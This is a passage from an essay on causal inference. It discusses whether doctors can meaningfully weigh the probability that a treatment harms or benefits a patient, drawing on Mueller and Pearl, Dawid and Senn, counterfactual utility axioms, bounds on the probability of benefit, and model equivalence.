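The trial shows no difference between the sexes, but combining it with the survey reveals one. Among the men, 30% avoid the drug and 70% of these survive, which is 21% of all men. In the trial, only 21% of men survive without the drug, so the men who avoid it account for all of these survivors, and every man who chooses it would have died without it. The men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men, which is also the share who survive with the drug in the trial, so every man who avoids it would have died with it. The drug would therefore save 49% of men and kill 21%. For women, the same method gives a 28% chance of benefit and no chance of harm.

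Dawid and Senn consider a doctor who treats patients only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm. This doctor would not treat men, because their 49% chance of benefit is less than three times their 21% chance of harm. Only 21% of the men would then survive, compared with 49% if they were treated. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

Mueller and Pearl point out that if doctors could identify the men whom the drug would kill, they could raise survival to 70%. In this example, doctors can identify them by asking each man whether he wants the drug, because the men who want it are exactly those who should get it. Dawid and Senn agree that doctors should use such information when they have it, but disagree with Mueller and Pearl about what to do when they don't.

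If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, Dawid and Senn are right. Letting 28 more men in every hundred die is a very great loss to accept for the sake of not having killed anyone. But this shows that the doctor gives harm too much weight, not that "harm" is meaningless. Jacinta's wish to be the one who rescues the child also has a meaning, although it isn't benevolent.

Dawid and Senn's practical doubts are harder to answer. The calculation requires the people in the trial and the survey to be alike, even in what they would choose. In the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, two groups of centres ran nearly identical trials, yet outcomes for patients taking the same drug differed between the groups.

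### Is it irrational to care about what would have happened?

Some critics argue that values of this kind are incoherent. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, respond to an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil about Russian roulette. A player must choose between one gun that kills with probability 1/6 and another that kills with probability 1/7. The player's utility is 1 for choosing the first gun and surviving when the second would have killed them, and 0.5 for the reverse. If the risks are independent, the expected utilities are

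$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 0.12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times \tfrac{6}{7} \approx 0.07$$

so the player chooses the more dangerous gun.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look reasonable in a courtroom. Suppose police rearrest one in six defendants if the judge releases them before trial, and one in seven if the judge demands cash bail. Demanding bail would then prevent the rearrest of 14% of defendants but cause the rearrest of 12% who would otherwise not have been rearrested. A judge who gives the second effect twice as much weight can reasonably choose release.

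Koch and colleagues prove that preferences that depend on counterfactuals can satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, as long as people rank what happens together with what would have happened. To get utilities that ignore counterfactuals, they have to add an axiom that counterfactual outcomes are irrelevant. Bradley and Stefánsson proved that similar preferences can't maximise expected utility, but they used a definition that counts only what actually happens. So consistency alone doesn't rule out a concern about harm.

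Their approach has costs. The decision maker must be able to rank even policies that treat only those patients who would benefit, although nobody may be able to carry out such a policy. Choices between real options can also go round in a circle. Suppose three treatments lead to these health scores, each equally likely and independent of the others:

| Treatment | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| First | 2, 4 or 9 |
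| Second | 1, 6 or 8 |
| Third | 3, 5 or 7 |

Someone who always picks the treatment more likely to give the better score will choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. In each pair, the chosen treatment has a 5/9 probability of giving the better score. Koch and colleagues respond to this cycle by saying that the three choices are different situations, because the patient misses out on something different in each. Scoring all three treatments together gives a consistent ranking, but the order of two treatments can then depend on which third one is on the list. Anyone who finds this dependence unacceptable has a reason to value only outcomes.

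Trials can still inform some counterfactual values. Koch and colleagues call a utility *additive* if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of only one option. For example, a patient might value survival at 1 and subtract 0.5 if they would have survived with the other option, whether or not they survive with the chosen one. In the hospital example, treatment is then worth $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in both the inert and the mixed model. Harm isn't additive, because it depends on whether the *same* patient would live under one option and die under the other.

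Koch and colleagues build on an earlier theorem, which shows that additive utilities are the only ones whose expected value we can always calculate from the chance of each outcome under each option. We can infer from the theorem that if the action criterion admits only interventions on the treatment, it should allow additive values and exclude harm. With only two options, an additive utility always recommends the same choice as some utility that ignores counterfactuals, but with three or more it may not.

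### Treatments that depend on the hidden coin

The inert and mixed models make the same predictions for every intervention on $X$ and $Y$, but not for every conceivable action. If a blood test revealed the gene and doctors treated only patients with $U=1$, everyone would survive in the mixed model, but half would still die in the inert model. Halpern and Piermont's conditional actions allow this kind of treatment rule, because their tests can refer to background inputs. Whether the models count as equivalent depends on the set of interventions, as with models B and C and the sleeping pill.

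If every conceivable intervention counts and something like the gene exists, the action criterion allows the family's hope to refer to something. If a patient's death is pure chance, with nothing beforehand that a test could detect, no such action is possible even in principle, and Dawid and Senn's objection is at its strongest.

Patients' own choices can sometimes replace the blood test. Suppose 80% of patients survive when they choose for themselves, compared with 50% in each half of the trial. This rules out the inert model, in which half survive whatever anyone chooses. Only 50% would survive if nobody had the treatment, so it must save at least 30% of patients. Since the treatment makes no difference on average, it must also kill at least 30% if everyone has it.

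Without such a survey, a trial gives wider limits. If $p$ is the chance of survival with the treatment and $q$ the chance without it, then

$$\max(0,\, p-q) \;\le\; P(\text{benefit}) \;\le\; \min(p,\, 1-q)$$

In the hospital, $p = q = 0.5$, so the benefit lies between 0 and 0.5. The inert and mixed models are at the two ends of this range. For Mueller and Pearl's drug, the trial alone puts the benefit for men between 0.28 and 0.49. Dawid and Senn give a case with the same trial results but a different survey, in which the range narrows only to between 0.28 and 0.40.

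Researchers can answer some counterfactual questions directly with special experiments. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim discuss how a person who would naturally follow one diet would have fared on another. Normally, researchers can't observe this, because that person follows the first diet. In *counterfactual randomisation*, they find out which diet each person was about to choose, then assign one at random. Some people who were about to follow the first diet end up on the second, so researchers can see how they fare on it.

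This doesn't work for harm. Yang and Bareinboim state that no randomised experiment can directly measure the probability that the same person would have one outcome with a treatment and the opposite outcome without it. They therefore divide Pearl's third level into questions that experiments can answer, at least in principle, and questions that they can't. Researchers can answer more of these questions with models that make stronger assumptions, but those models are harder to prove wrong. The action criterion can readily admit values that depend on questions experiments can answer. Values that depend on the other questions require either a way to observe something like $U$ or an assumption that no trial of the treatment can check.

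### Relabelling the coin

Values shouldn't depend on differences that come only from how someone wrote a model down. Suppose we rewrite the inert model with a new coin, $V = 1 - U$, so that its equation becomes $Y := 1 - V$. The patients who had a 0 now have a 1, but each of them lives or dies as before, with or without treatment. No observation, intervention or counterfactual distinguishes the two versions.

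*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) gives a general account of such harmless changes. Chen and Du call two models *exogenously isomorphic* if, roughly, we can translate the hidden inputs of one into those of the other while keeping the causal order, the probabilities and the effects of each input. Such models give the same answer to every counterfactual question. Chen and Du conclude that we can answer every causal question without recovering the hidden inputs exactly, just as people can answer "what if" questions without fully understanding the physical world.

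Relabelling the coin does not turn the mixed model into the inert model, because the new label would depend on the treatment. If we define $V = X \oplus U$, the mixed model's equation becomes $Y := V$, and in the hospital's records $V$ would behave like a fair coin unrelated to the treatment. But the same patient has one value of $V$ if treated and the other if not, so $V$ is an effect of the treatment and not a background input. Chen and Du's translation uses only the hidden inputs, so it excludes this relabelling.

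Researchers often say that data and assumptions identify a model "up to" some kind of equivalence, meaning that any two models that fit them are equivalent in that way. Kori and Russo recommend choosing the weakest equivalence that still preserves the predictions, interventions or decisions someone needs. If we apply this to values, a patient who cares only about survival could treat the inert and mixed models as equivalent. A doctor who cares about harm would need a finer equivalence that distinguishes them, but could still ignore whether a model represents the gene as 0 or 1.
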